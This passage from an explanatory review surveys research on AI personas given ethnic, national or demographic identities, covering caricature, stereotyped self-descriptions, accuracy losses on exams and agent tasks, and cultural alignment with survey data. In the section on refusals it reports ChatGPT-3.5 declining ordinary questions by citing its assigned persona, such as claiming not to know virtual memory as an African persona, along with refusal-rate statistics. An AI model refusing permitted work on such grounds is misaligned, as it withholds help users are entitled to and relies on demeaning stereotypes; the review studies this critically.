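3. **Build the persona-topic axis.** A statistical test picks out the words that distinguish the default-topic texts from the default-persona texts. Here it might find "heritage" and "familia" on one side, and "engine" and "mileage" on the other. The researchers average the embeddings of the words on each side and subtract the topic average from the persona average. The result is a direction that runs from talk about cars to talk about being Hispanic.
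4. **Score the exaggeration.** The researchers calculate how closely each text points in that direction, using cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. They average the results for each set of texts and rescale them.

If *a* is the average similarity of the default-persona texts, *b* that of the default-topic texts and *s* that of the target texts, the score is

(*s* − *a*) / (*b* − *a*).

With invented values of *a* = −0.20, *b* = 0.30 and *s* = 0.15, the score is (0.15 + 0.20) / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the comments lie 70% of the way from ordinary car talk to generic talk about being Hispanic. If their average similarity, *s*, were −0.10 instead, the score would be 0.20, and the persona would mostly be talking about cars.

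The rescaling is needed because the same raw similarity can mean different things for different personas and topics. If the defaults for another persona and topic were 0.10 and 0.20, the same target value of 0.15 would give a score of only 0.50.

### Which personas came out as caricatures

The researchers applied the method to GPT-4 with 15 personas, which varied in age, politics, race or gender and included a plain "person". The forum setting used 30 topics, each in a general and a specific version, such as "cars" and overcoming a fear of driving, and the interview setting used contentious questions from American opinion surveys. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default at better than chance, and in the interviews with over 95% accuracy. Because individuation was nearly universal, the personas differed mainly in their exaggeration scores.

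In the forum, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest caricature scores. The interviews produced the same top five, except that an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona. In a typical failure, GPT-4 commented as a non-binary person on a guide to reading guitar music. It wrote about empowerment and the acceptance it had found among guitarists, and said almost nothing about reading music. When it commented as a man, it praised the guide's clear steps and diagrams.

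The low score of the Asian persona surprised the researchers. They suggest that it may reflect the model's implicit default, the kind of person it writes as when nobody specifies one. If that default already resembles the model's idea of an Asian person, adding the label will change little. They offer no separate test of this conjecture. The low score shows only that the persona kept to the subject, so it does not rule out that the model stereotypes Asian people.

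Caricature fell as topics became more specific. General topics in health, philosophy and religion, and education produced some of the most caricature. When the researchers then tested health-related topics at five levels of detail, the scores fell as the detail increased. A broad topic gives a model little else to write about, so it relies more on the persona than it does when a precise question requires particular content.

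This is fairly good news for assistants, since most users want something specific. A user who asks a Mexican persona how to reset a particular router leaves it little room to talk about heritage. But people also chat with assistants, and a company that gives its product an ethnic identity probably wants them to. Karen Attiah's question about how Liv celebrated its heritage was nearly the worst case, because the topic was the persona itself. The score is also harder to interpret in such cases, since the words that mark the topic start to overlap with those that mark the persona.

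The method compares GPT-4 only with itself. No real Hispanic drivers wrote comments, so we do not know whether theirs would have scored 0.05 or 0.30 on the same scale. Some people bring their background into a conversation about cars. The score is more useful for ranking personas and prompts than for judging how much identity is too much.

A product's persona contains more than a demographic label. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put caricatured personas into simulated social networks and found that the networks became polarised mainly because of instructions about a persona's inner character, rather than demographic labels alone. The study concerned crowds of simulated users, but it is a reason to suspect that Liv's sassy personality contributed to the caricature along with its race.

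### Self-descriptions from people and from newer models

*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares personas with real people, which CoMPosT does not, on a task close to what Attiah asked of Liv. In the study, 126 Americans answered six open questions about themselves, such as what they value and what an average day is like. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as personas matched to those people. The prompts gave race alone; race and age; race, age and gender; or a full profile that added occupation, nationality and relationship status. With three models and four prompts for each person, this made 1,512 personas.

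Participants of every race wrote mostly about work, family and things they liked, while the models wrote about race. The words that distinguished Black personas from White ones included "Atlanta", "jazz" and "resilience", and those that distinguished Hispanic personas included "abuela" (grandmother), "salsa" and "arroz" (rice). Asian personas mentioned "kimchi", "immigrant" and "expectations". The words that distinguished the Hispanic participants' own writing included "technical", "science" and "God".

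Real people sometimes mentioned stereotypical themes too. For example, "math" and "anime" were marked words among the Asian participants. A word list can show that a model overuses a theme, but not that the theme is false of everyone, and avoiding any mention of math would not make a persona more authentic.

The texts written for minority personas were also more alike. The researchers measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between a group's texts. The results below are for prompts that gave only a race.

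| Group | Diversity of model texts | Diversity of human texts |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The human groups were about equally diverse, while the models gave White personas much more variety than the rest. The Asian persona, which had a low caricature score in the earlier study, was among the least varied. Each human group had 21 to 28 people, too few to settle small differences, but the differences between the models' personas were large.

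Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report that minority personas scored high on "novelty", which they read as a sign that models exaggerate the differences between races. They calculate novelty as twice the gap between the average distance within a group and the average distance within the whole collection. A group can therefore score as novel just because its texts closely resemble one another, so the novelty scores largely restate the diversity result.

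Adding personal details to the prompt helped somewhat. Across all groups, diversity rose from 1.621 with race alone to 1.713 with the full profile, which closed about a third of the gap to the 1.910 measured for people. Race was still the dominant theme. Designers who give an ethnic persona details such as a job and a marriage can expect this to reduce the caricature but not eliminate it.

The models' texts were also more cheerful than the people's, especially for minority personas. On one automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, texts by Hispanic personas averaged 0.81 and those by Hispanic participants averaged 0.48. The researchers call this benevolent bias, because praising a group's resilience and vibrant culture still stereotypes its members. Assistants tend to be cheerful in any persona, which probably explains part of the difference. A review that looks only for insults can easily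 miss this kind of praise.

The comparison is uneven because the models' prompts began with a race, while the participants were simply asked about themselves. People might also have written more about their heritage if a researcher had first told them to answer as a Hispanic woman. The study therefore shows how models respond when a prompt puts the label first, which is also what an operator does when creating an ethnic persona. It does not show that the models can produce nothing else about Hispanic women.

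### Stereotypes that the caricature score misses

A persona can stay on topic and still be a stereotype, as Cheng and colleagues point out in their results. When GPT-4 posted as a woman with no topic given, it praised a new vacuum cleaner for making its cleaning routine easier. No other persona showed this interest in housework, yet the woman persona had low caricature scores. The exaggeration score measures how far talk of identity crowds out the topic, and the vacuum cleaner post doesn't mention identity.

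*Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for particular stereotypes in GPT-5-nano, Ministral-14B and Qwen 3.5-9B, using personas that varied in race, gender, income and age. Each persona completed two questionnaires that psychologists had designed for people, one on aggression and one on submissive behaviour. The prompts named a race but did not ask for any stereotypical trait.

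All three models made Asian male personas more submissive than otherwise identical White ones, by 5.0 to 11.8 points on a scale from 16 to 80. The submissive Asian man is an old American stereotype, but the caricature score would probably not detect it, because a persona can be submissive without mentioning that it is Asian. The low score in 2023 is therefore consistent with the submissive personas in 2026.

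The models' results differed on aggression, measured on a scale from 29 to 145. Ministral rated Black men 21 points higher than White men, and Indigenous men 33 points higher. Qwen's differences were in the same direction but less than half as large, and its answers varied more from run to run. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference between White men and Black, Hispanic or Indigenous men, and it rated Asian men as less aggressive than White men.

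Ministral's minority personas were, on average, about as aggressive as those of the other two models, but its White persona was unusually mild, averaging 76 compared with 97 in GPT-5-nano and 94 in Qwen. A tester who looked only at the gap between two personas would not know whether one was unusually mild or the other unusually aggressive.

GPT-5-nano's answers were restrained about race but not about class. It rated people on lower incomes 13 points higher for aggression than people on middle incomes. Wang, Shi and colleagues think OpenAI may have targeted racial stereotypes specifically. That would fit the results, but a questionnaire can't show how OpenAI trained the model. If they are right, a model may pass a familiar test on race while keeping stereotypes that fewer people check, which could easily include regional ones.

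These are the most recent models in this line of work, but all three are small, and their makers sell more capable ones. The researchers also interviewed 12 users of AI companions, but they did not give the two questionnaires to people, so the scores show how the personas differ from one another, not from real people. A fixed list of answers also does not always limit a label's effect. Race made little difference to answers about public policy in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, but it made a large difference to answers to these questions about temperament.

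Some of the most useful evidence on regional identities comes from readers who know the place. In *TALES* (2025), Indian participants examined stories about their own cultures that language models had written. In one story, schoolchildren in Rajasthan wore angrakhi and lehenga, traditional clothes that a participant said were suited to festivals, not an ordinary school day. Another story, set in Kolkata, mentioned "Kolkata fish curry" where a local writer would have named the specific dish. One reader concluded that "the writer is not from India".

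The models were telling stories about India rather than claiming to be Indian, so this is not a test of personas. But the complaint is very close to misportrayal, because the stories relied on what outsiders associate with the culture. It took someone who had been to school in India to object to the uniform. A measure of how far identity displaces the topic would not detect the problem, since the clothes and the curry are part of the story.

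## How an assigned identity changes reasoning and task performance

A persona may change how a model describes a school uniform, which depends on local culture, but it could also affect work that has the same correct answer everywhere, such as a physics problem or a database query. A model that learns to predict what particular people would write also learns to predict their mistakes. If its training text associates a group with ignorance of physics, the model may get physics questions wrong when prompted to act as a member of that group.

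### The 2023 experiment on exam questions

*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) was the first extensive study of how an assigned identity changes a model's reasoning and task performance. The models tested are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the study's design.

The researchers tested 19 personas based on race, religion, gender, disability and political affiliation on 24 sets of questions. Twenty-two sets came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as law, chemistry and history. One tested reasoning about sports, and one asked for short Python programs. The main model was the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. The researchers ran each persona on each set nine times, three times for each of three wordings of the persona prompt, and averaged the results.

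The baseline for every persona was a persona called "Human", which received the same three wordings. This matters because any added prompt can disrupt a model's performance. The "Human" persona scored about as well as the model with no persona prompt, so the added text did little harm by itself.

The physically disabled and religious personas lost more than 35% of the baseline's accuracy. This is a relative figure, so a fall from 60% correct to 39% would be a 35% loss. Losses were larger on some subjects, with the religious persona losing 69% on college chemistry and the disabled persona losing 64% on high school world history.

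The effects of race were much smaller. The Caucasian persona showed no significant overall drop. The African persona scored significantly lower on four of the 24 sets, and the Asian persona stayed close to the baseline overall but lost almost 20% on some sets. The 35% figure comes from disability and religion personas, so it doesn't measure the effect of giving an assistant an ethnic identity.

The researchers also report that 80% of the personas showed bias, but they count a persona as biased if its accuracy drops significantly on at least one set. At their significance level of 0.05, each test has about a 2.5% chance of finding a drop where there is none. Across 24 independent tests, a persona with no effect would show at least one drop about 46% of the time, since 1 − 0.975²⁴ ≈ 0.46. The African label probably did reduce accuracy in a few subjects, because that persona had four drops and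 chance alone would produce 0.6 on average.

Gupta and colleagues tested three other models less thoroughly, with 12 personas, one wording and one run. In GPT-4-Turbo, five personas differed significantly from the baseline overall, but none of the five was racial. Llama-2-70B showed more difference by race than the June version of ChatGPT-3.5 did. The next version of ChatGPT-3.5, from November 2023, showed the most, with scores that differed significantly between at least two racial personas on 23 of the 24 sets. The small effect of race in the June model was therefore not typical of models in 2023.

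### Refusals and silent errors

Some personas scored lower because the model declined to answer and gave the persona as its reason. Answering as an African person, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it was "not familiar with the technical details of virtual memory" and that its expertise lay in "culture, history, and traditions". As a physically disabled person, it said it could not do calculations. But when researchers directly asked it whether disabled people are worse at mathematics, it rejected the idea, so an operator who only asked the model about its prejudices would have missed the problem.

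Such refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's. The share was below 11% for personas based on race, gender or politics, so nearly all the racial personas' errors were ordinary wrong answers, many of which the baseline would also have given.

The researchers also checked whether personas cause silent errors, which are wrong answers that give no hint of the persona's influence. They compared pairs of personas on questions that both had answered. The gaps narrowed where refusals had been common but did not disappear. For example, the Donald Trump supporter persona scored 39% lower than the Barack Obama supporter persona on college mathematics. That figure is rough because the check used one wording and one run, and the mathematics set has only 99 questions. None of the five pairs was racial, so the check does not show whether ethnic labels cause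 silent errors.

If a product's assistant declines to explain virtual memory on the grounds that it is African, the customer will know that something is wrong and may well post a screenshot. But a customer who gets a wrong answer because of the assigned identity will probably blame the model in general or fail to notice, so the operator can detect the loss of accuracy only by comparing scores over many questions.

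Refusals have become rarer in several families of models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open models from different generations with 15 personas. When the task was to rate how offensive a text was, Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama-3.2-3B only 0.1%. Qwen1.5-32B refused 17% of the time, and its successor Qwen2.5-32B never did. But refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% in Gemma-7B to 13% in Gemma-2-9B.

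These rates overstate the effect of personas. Llama-2-13B refused about 75% of the time without one, so the personas added 12 percentage points. Across the experiment, the choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona. Refusals averaged 1.4% on the logic task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that researchers have overestimated the effects of personas.

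The Black persona drew the most refusals, 14.7% on average, but the White persona was close behind at 12.3%. The refusals seem to reflect caution about race more than a stereotype that Black people cannot do the task. The prompts also asked how "a Black person" would label a text, without telling the model to be one. Declining to speak for all Black people is defensible, and very different from claiming that an African would not understand computers.

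### What the prompts asked for

All three prompt wordings in the 2023 experiment did more than assign an identity. One told the model that its answers should "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", another required "strict accordance with the nature of this identity", and the third called it critical to stay true to the role's characteristics. Such instructions encourage a model to consider what a member of the group would not know. An operator who writes "You are a Yoruba man from Lagos" wants the assistant to sound local without losing its knowledge of subjects such as chemistry.

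The model must still have treated some groups as less able than people in general, because the "Human" persona received the same instruction to mirror its own abilities and lost nothing. But the losses under a normal product prompt could be much smaller. The researchers considered the plain wording "You are" followed by the persona, but did not include it in the main experiment. Wording did affect the losses, since the disabled persona's average loss was 53% under one of the three instructions, compared with 40% across all three.

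Gupta and colleagues then tried to correct the personas' effect on accuracy by adding an instruction. They tested this on the June ChatGPT-3.5, using two pairs of personas and four sets of questions for each pair. The table gives the relative gap in accuracy between the two personas in each pair, averaged over the four sets. Where they tried several wordings of an instruction, it gives a figure for each.

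| Instruction added | Gap, able-bodied and disabled (%) | Gap, atheist and religious (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 53 |
| Do not refuse to answer | 48, 26 | 51, 46 |
| Do your best | 39, 51 | 83, 71 |
| Avoid stereotypes | 35, 33 | 40, 44 |
| Treat this role as being as able as any human | 25, 25 | 54, 59 |
| Be an expert in the subject | 48, 26, 50 | 64, 74, 20 |
| Be a historian, lawyer, physicist or other named expert, to suit the questions | 6 | 1 |

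The researchers' statement that their general instructions had "minimal to no effect" is slightly too harsh, since telling the model to treat the role as being as able as any human nearly halved the gap for disability. But the same instruction did nothing for the religious persona, and an operator could not have known in advance whether it would help. Asking the model to do its best made the religious persona perform much worse, possibly because the instruction also told the model to stay within the limits of the role.

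Only adding a matching profession, such as "a physically disabled historian" for history questions, came close to removing the gap. The operator of a tax assistant could use this method because it knows what its customers will ask, but a general assistant may get questions on too many subjects for one profession to match. The researchers did not test any of these corrections on a racial persona, so the evidence on whether they work for ethnic personas is indirect.

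Larger models seem easier to correct when irrelevant persona details harm their performance. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models personas with irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, and tested them on 27 tasks in mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge. They tried two ways to reduce the harm. One was to tell the model that irrelevant details should not affect the quality of its answers, and the other was to have it answer without a persona and then revise its answer in character. Both methods failed on the smaller models but brought the harm closer to zero in the two largest, which had 70 and 72 billion parameters.

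Answering first and revising afterwards suits a localized assistant because the operator usually wants the local identity to affect the tone but not the facts. However, this requires generating every answer twice.

### The agent that lost at cards

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by running commands or using other software. An agent's error may cause a wrong purchase or a damaged database, and the user may see only the result. In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested whether personas affect this kind of work. They gave 23 personas to GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B and ran the models on five benchmarks: household chores in a simulated home, online shopping, operating-system commands, database queries and a card game.

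The card game comes from *AgentBench* (2023), a collection of tests for agents. The model controls a team of fish with different abilities and takes turns against a team run by a simple program.

Cao and colleagues' most striking result is from this game. DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 with no persona and 45.0 when told that it was from Africa. The loss is 26.2 percentage points, or 37% in relative terms. The researchers write it as "26.2%", which is easy to mistake for the kind of relative figure that Gupta and colleagues use. These are the card game scores for all the personas based on race or origin:

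| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

Seventeen of the 18 persona scores were below the baseline. In GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3, every persona scored below it, including the White and American ones. The average loss was similar in all three models, at 10.8, 12.3 and 13.6 points. The lowest-scoring persona was American in GPT-4o-mini, African in DeepSeek-V3 and White in Qwen3. If a widely shared stereotype about who is good at strategy caused the losses, the models should agree more on which persona scores lowest.

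A simpler explanation for much of the loss is that the added text itself disrupted the models. Each task with a persona began with a message assigning the role and a prewritten reply in which the model agreed and offered to answer questions. The baseline had neither. That reply suits a chatbot better than an agent playing a game, so it could have hurt performance somewhat whatever the identity.

All the personas received the same two messages, so a general effect of the prompt cannot explain the differences between them. DeepSeek-V3 scored 32 points higher as a White person than as someone from Africa. This gap came from either the labels or chance, and which is more likely depends on the number of games.

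Cao and colleagues do not report task counts or margins of error. Every household-chore score is an even whole percentage, which suggests there were 50 tasks. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so GPT-4o-mini's baseline of 52% would have a standard error of about 7 points over 50 tasks. No persona based on race or origin changed a household score by more than 6 points in any model, so these changes could easily be noise.

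The researchers see a gender stereotype in GPT-4o-mini's results on household tasks, where the male persona reached 88% of the baseline and the female persona 108%. Out of 50 tasks, the male persona completed 23, the female persona 28 and the baseline 26. These differences are too small to show that the model stereotypes men as bad at housework.

The card game result is harder to judge because the number of games cannot be worked out from the scores. If the scores were simple win rates, the standard error of the difference between 71.2 and 45.0 would be about 15 points with 20 games, 9.5 with 50 and 6.7 with 100. The African persona's drop would then be less than two standard errors with 20 games, which is not convincing, but almost four with 100. The drop is also the largest of the 69 differences on this game, one for each pairing of three models and 23 personas, and the largest of many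 noisy differences is usually an overestimate.

The general pattern of losses is more convincing than the size of any one loss. However, each model's personas are all compared with a single baseline score, so a baseline that was high by chance would make them all look worse. Scores on the other benchmarks changed little, by at most 3 points for database queries and shopping and by about 6 for operating-system commands.

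### Separating the identity from the prompt

Other experiments show that irrelevant text in a persona prompt can reduce accuracy. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave models names such as Muhammad, Yumi and Gustavo, or told them that their favourite colour was green. Depending on the model, these details significantly affected performance on 14% to 59% of the tasks, mostly for the worse. The largest drops were almost 30 percentage points. Stereotypes are not a plausible explanation for the harm done by a favourite colour.

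Their measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it takes the worst result among 12 names or six colours for each task. But a separate analysis of the average effect also found a significant loss. An operator that names its assistant Tunde to avoid the caricature a Yoruba label can bring should therefore still check that the name doesn't make the assistant's answers worse.

The content of a persona also matters. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" in seven models. Results varied more across personas than across paraphrases in every model and on every dataset. If only wording mattered, the two sets should have varied by similar amounts. However, the personas included occupations as well as social identities, so the result does not show how much an ethnic label contributes.

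It seems that adding a persona can lower accuracy whatever the persona contains, and that its content can change the score further. Cao and colleagues cannot tell how much of the 26.2 points is due to each effect, because they did not test a placebo persona, such as one with a favourite colour, in the same two opening messages.

### When the identity fits the task

The experiments so far mostly used tasks to which an ethnic identity should be irrelevant. Operators are more likely to assign one in the hope of getting better answers to local questions, which should be tested separately. For *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo family life, food, funerals, proverbs and similar topics, and native speakers checked them. One question is how a family would interpret a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces.

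Eight models answered the questions without a persona and with ten Igbo personas, which combined five roles, such as a teenage boy, a married woman and a professor, with two Nigerian states, Imo and Ebonyi. The researchers compared accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The personas raised GPT-4o mini's score by an average of 1.6 points and changed GPT-OSS-120B's by only 0.3. They lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model made specifically for Africa. GPT-OSS-20B lost 8.5 points, but this is weak evidence about personas because the model used up its word limit on reasoning and left many answers blank.

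Llama 3.3 and AfriqueQwen had already answered about 99% of the questions correctly in English, so a persona could hardly improve their accuracy. When the whole prompt was in Igbo, Llama's accuracy fell to 46.1% and AfriqueQwen's to 74.4%. Language therefore affected accuracy far more than identity did. A company that wants to serve Igbo speakers would do better to improve how its model handles Igbo than to tell the model it comes from Imo.

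The models are from 2024 and 2025, and a persona might help more in conversation than in a multiple-choice test. Still, the gains were tiny even though the questions were about the group that the label named, which is close to the best case for an identity label.

The effects of language and identity are harder to separate in Xu and Abdullah (2026), *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*. Researchers test mental health software with simulated patients, and most of the clinically validated patients are in English. Xu and Abdullah took 12 of these patients, with different scores on a standard depression questionnaire, and changed their nationality and language. The new patients were Chinese and spoke Mandarin, Bangladeshi and spoke Bengali, or Indian and spoke Hindi. The rest of the prompt stayed in English.

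An AI therapist running on GPT-4o-mini interviewed every patient. Five models, including GPT-4o-mini, then read the interviews in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed, without seeing the scores. They were most accurate on the English interviews. Llama3-8B's accuracy fell from 84% in English to 45% in Bengali, slightly worse than guessing. Xu and Abdullah conclude that changing the nationality and language in a prompt is not enough to preserve the severity of a patient's depression.

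The results support a narrower conclusion. All five judges read the same Bengali interviews, and GPT-4o-mini ranked 92% of the pairs correctly, so the interviews must have kept most of the clinical information. Llama3-8B failed largely because it reads Bengali poorly. GPT-4o-mini misranked two more of the 66 pairs in Bengali than in English, and six more in Mandarin, its weakest language here. Since each patient appears in 11 pairs, one or two unclear interviews could account for these extra errors.

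The experiment also changed the patient's nationality and language together, as Xu and Abdullah acknowledge. A Bangladeshi patient who spoke English would have shown the effect of nationality alone. Language is the more likely cause of any blurring, given how much accuracy Llama 3.3 lost on questions in Igbo. Some differences may be realistic, because people describe depression differently in different places, but no clinician or native speaker checked the interviews.

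### Whether newer models still do it

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 experiment on the frontier models of 2026, but much of the indirect evidence suggests that the effect has shrunk. GPT-4-Turbo showed less bias than the other models in the original study, and later Llama and Qwen models almost stopped refusing. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) tested combinations of race, gender and age on three newer models, GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B. The best-performing personas differed only slightly from the baseline in accuracy, but this comparison could miss personas that performed poorly.

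Newer and larger models have not always done better. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5 was worse than the June version, and Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models were no less sensitive to irrelevant details, although corrective prompts worked better on them.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) covers the most recent models, but it varies the nationality of names in the questions rather than the identity assigned to the model. The researchers asked 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, to reason about statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party", and compared the results with questions that used the letters X and Y instead of names. For 23 of the models, scores with names of any nationality differed from scores with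 letters by at most 4.7 points. By contrast, Opus 4.7's score fell by more than 55 points when the researchers replaced "incorrect" or "invalid" in a question with "not correct" or "not valid".

These models seem much more sensitive to grammar than to nationality. But the names belonged to people in the questions, and assigning an identity to the assistant itself might have a different effect.

In 2023, some models refused to answer questions and cited their assigned ethnicity or disability as the reason they didn't know the answer. Such refusals are probably now rare in the best models, but smaller drops in performance, with no refusal to signal them, are harder to rule out. Current models get most of the old exam questions right, so repeating the experiment with the same questions could miss a drop that would appear in more difficult work, such as a long task for an agent.

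## Whether country personas answer as people in that country do

People in different countries answer questions about divorce, authority or trust in strangers differently, so an identity label is more likely to help with these than with exam questions. By default, language models tend to answer them as people in rich Western countries do, and naming another country often moves the answers closer to those of people there.

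Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the survey answers of people in a given country. Giving a model a country persona often improves the match, though much more for some countries than for others, and a closer match does not always make a better assistant.

### How researchers measure cultural alignment

Researchers usually compare country personas against the World Values Survey, which has asked large representative samples in 120 countries and territories about their values. They give a model some of the same questions, with and without a persona prompt naming the country, and check whether the persona brings the model's answers closer to those of people in that country.

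A common version uses ten questions, on matters such as happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God and whether abortion is justifiable. A statistical method reduces the ten answers to two coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, named after the two political scientists who designed it. The horizontal coordinate runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The vertical one runs from traditional to secular values. If a country lies at (*x*₁, *y*₁) and a model at (*x*₂, *y*₂), the distance between them is

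√((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*y*₁ − *y*₂)²).

Suppose an invented country lies at (−1.5, −1.0) and a model with no label lies at (2.5, 0.5). The distance between them is √(4.0² + 1.5²), or about 4.27. If adding the country's label moves the model to (−0.9, −0.2), the distance falls to √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, a drop of about three quarters.

The map compares averages, so a persona could land exactly on its country's point while giving the same answers every time, even though people within any country give different answers.

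### What naming a country does

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five OpenAI models and 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, later published in PNAS Nexus (2024). They told each model that it was "an average human being" born and living in the country, so the label described the model itself, as a survey respondent. For every model except GPT-3, they averaged the results over ten wordings of the prompt.

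When the prompt named no country, GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 from Finland's on the map and 4.10 from Jordan's. Naming the country reduced the distance for Jordan to 0.36 and the average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought the answers closer for 71% of countries.

This is good evidence in favour of labels. GPT-4o must have learned a fair amount about Jordanian values in training, and a short prompt was enough to draw it out. Answers also moved closer to local values for 78% of countries with GPT-4 and 81% with GPT-4-turbo.

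The same label made GPT-4o's answers much less accurate for some countries. Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, Switzerland's from 0.45 to 2.48 and Taiwan's from 2.40 to 3.94. GPT-4o's default answers happened to be close to Finland's survey answers, and telling it to be Finnish moved its answers at least 2.23 units from those defaults. A company in Helsinki would have done better without the label, but could have learned this only by checking the answers against the survey.

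A later paper, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), found much the same in models that anyone can download. Naming the country partly corrected the Western lean. Prompts optimised by a program did better on average but still failed for some countries.

### Chinese personas and American answers

In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave ten American and ten Chinese models 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable, and a separate 36-item questionnaire about moral concerns such as loyalty and care. In the survey prompt, they told the model "You are a Chinese national", told it that it was American, or gave no nationality. They ran every version in both English and Chinese.

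The researchers rescaled each set of ratings to remove any general tendency to rate high or low, then used cosine similarity to compare the models with thousands of individual respondents. A high similarity therefore means that a model and a person agree about which actions are more justifiable than others, even if one is stricter overall.

The models resembled Americans more than Chinese people on both questionnaires, whichever country the models came from. On the values survey without a persona, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. A persona that matched the respondents' nationality raised similarity by only 0.038 compared with one that did not, and a matching language raised it by 0.042. Even together, these increases were far too small to close the gap.

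A few questions accounted for much of the difference. The models and the American respondents both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable.

The effect looks much weaker than the one Tao and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. People within a country disagree, so no single set of answers can match every individual as closely as it can match the national average. Taday Morocho and colleagues also found little benefit when they compared personas with individual Americans. The questions differed too, and an average over 107 countries can hide a country where the label has little effect.

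Giving Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Ernie 4.5 a nationality also led them to answer survey questions they had consistently refused without one, such as whether abortion is justifiable. Researchers may welcome this, but an operator that adds a nationality to make its assistant friendlier may find that the assistant now offers opinions on abortion.

### Closer answers with less variety

Some developers go beyond prompts and fine-tune a model (train it further) on a country's survey answers. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, measured how this affects the variety of the answers. They used six small open models and 80 real survey respondents from each of 14 countries. For each respondent, they wrote a persona with the same country, region, sex, age, education, social class and marital status, and had the models answer 31 of the survey's questions as that persona.

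They scored the similarity of two answers with a measure called soft accuracy. For a question with *k* ordered options, the soft accuracy of answers *a* and *b* is

1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*k* − 1).

On a four-point scale, answers of 2 and 3 have a soft accuracy of 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. When the options have no order, identical answers score 1 and different answers score 0. Alignment is the average soft accuracy between each persona and the real person it copies. Diversity is the average of one minus the soft accuracy between personas from different countries. The researchers multiply both by 100.

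The real respondents had a diversity score of 37.9, while the six models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 with persona prompts alone. Fine-tuning on other respondents' answers raised every model's alignment, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but reduced diversity to below 11 in all six. One version of Gemma-2 fell to 0.5, with its personas from 14 countries giving almost identical answers. On a typical question, the real respondents chose 3.6 different options between them, the models with persona prompts alone chose 2.1 to 2.7, and the fine-tuned models chose 1.1 to 1.7.

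The large loss of diversity came from fine-tuning, so an operator that only writes a persona prompt would not cause it. But models given only a prompt were already less varied than people. Before fine-tuning, models with higher alignment also tended to have lower diversity, though six models are too few to establish a general rule.

Part of the trade-off comes from how the researchers measure alignment. Suppose 70% of a group answer yes to a question, 30% answer no, and nothing in a persona's description indicates which answer it should give. A model that always says yes scores 0.70 on average, while one that says yes 70% of the time scores only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model therefore scores higher by ignoring the minority. The researchers also set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so even a model that had learned the 70–30 split exactly would always have answered yes.

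This can't explain all of the results. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" for every persona. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the models defaulting to a cautious middle option close to most people's answers, but always choosing "trust somewhat" would have scored higher.

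Average alignment can also rise while alignment with a subgroup falls. Among the Nigerians whom the models matched worst, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after fine-tuning, although three of the other models improved.

### Several personas for one country

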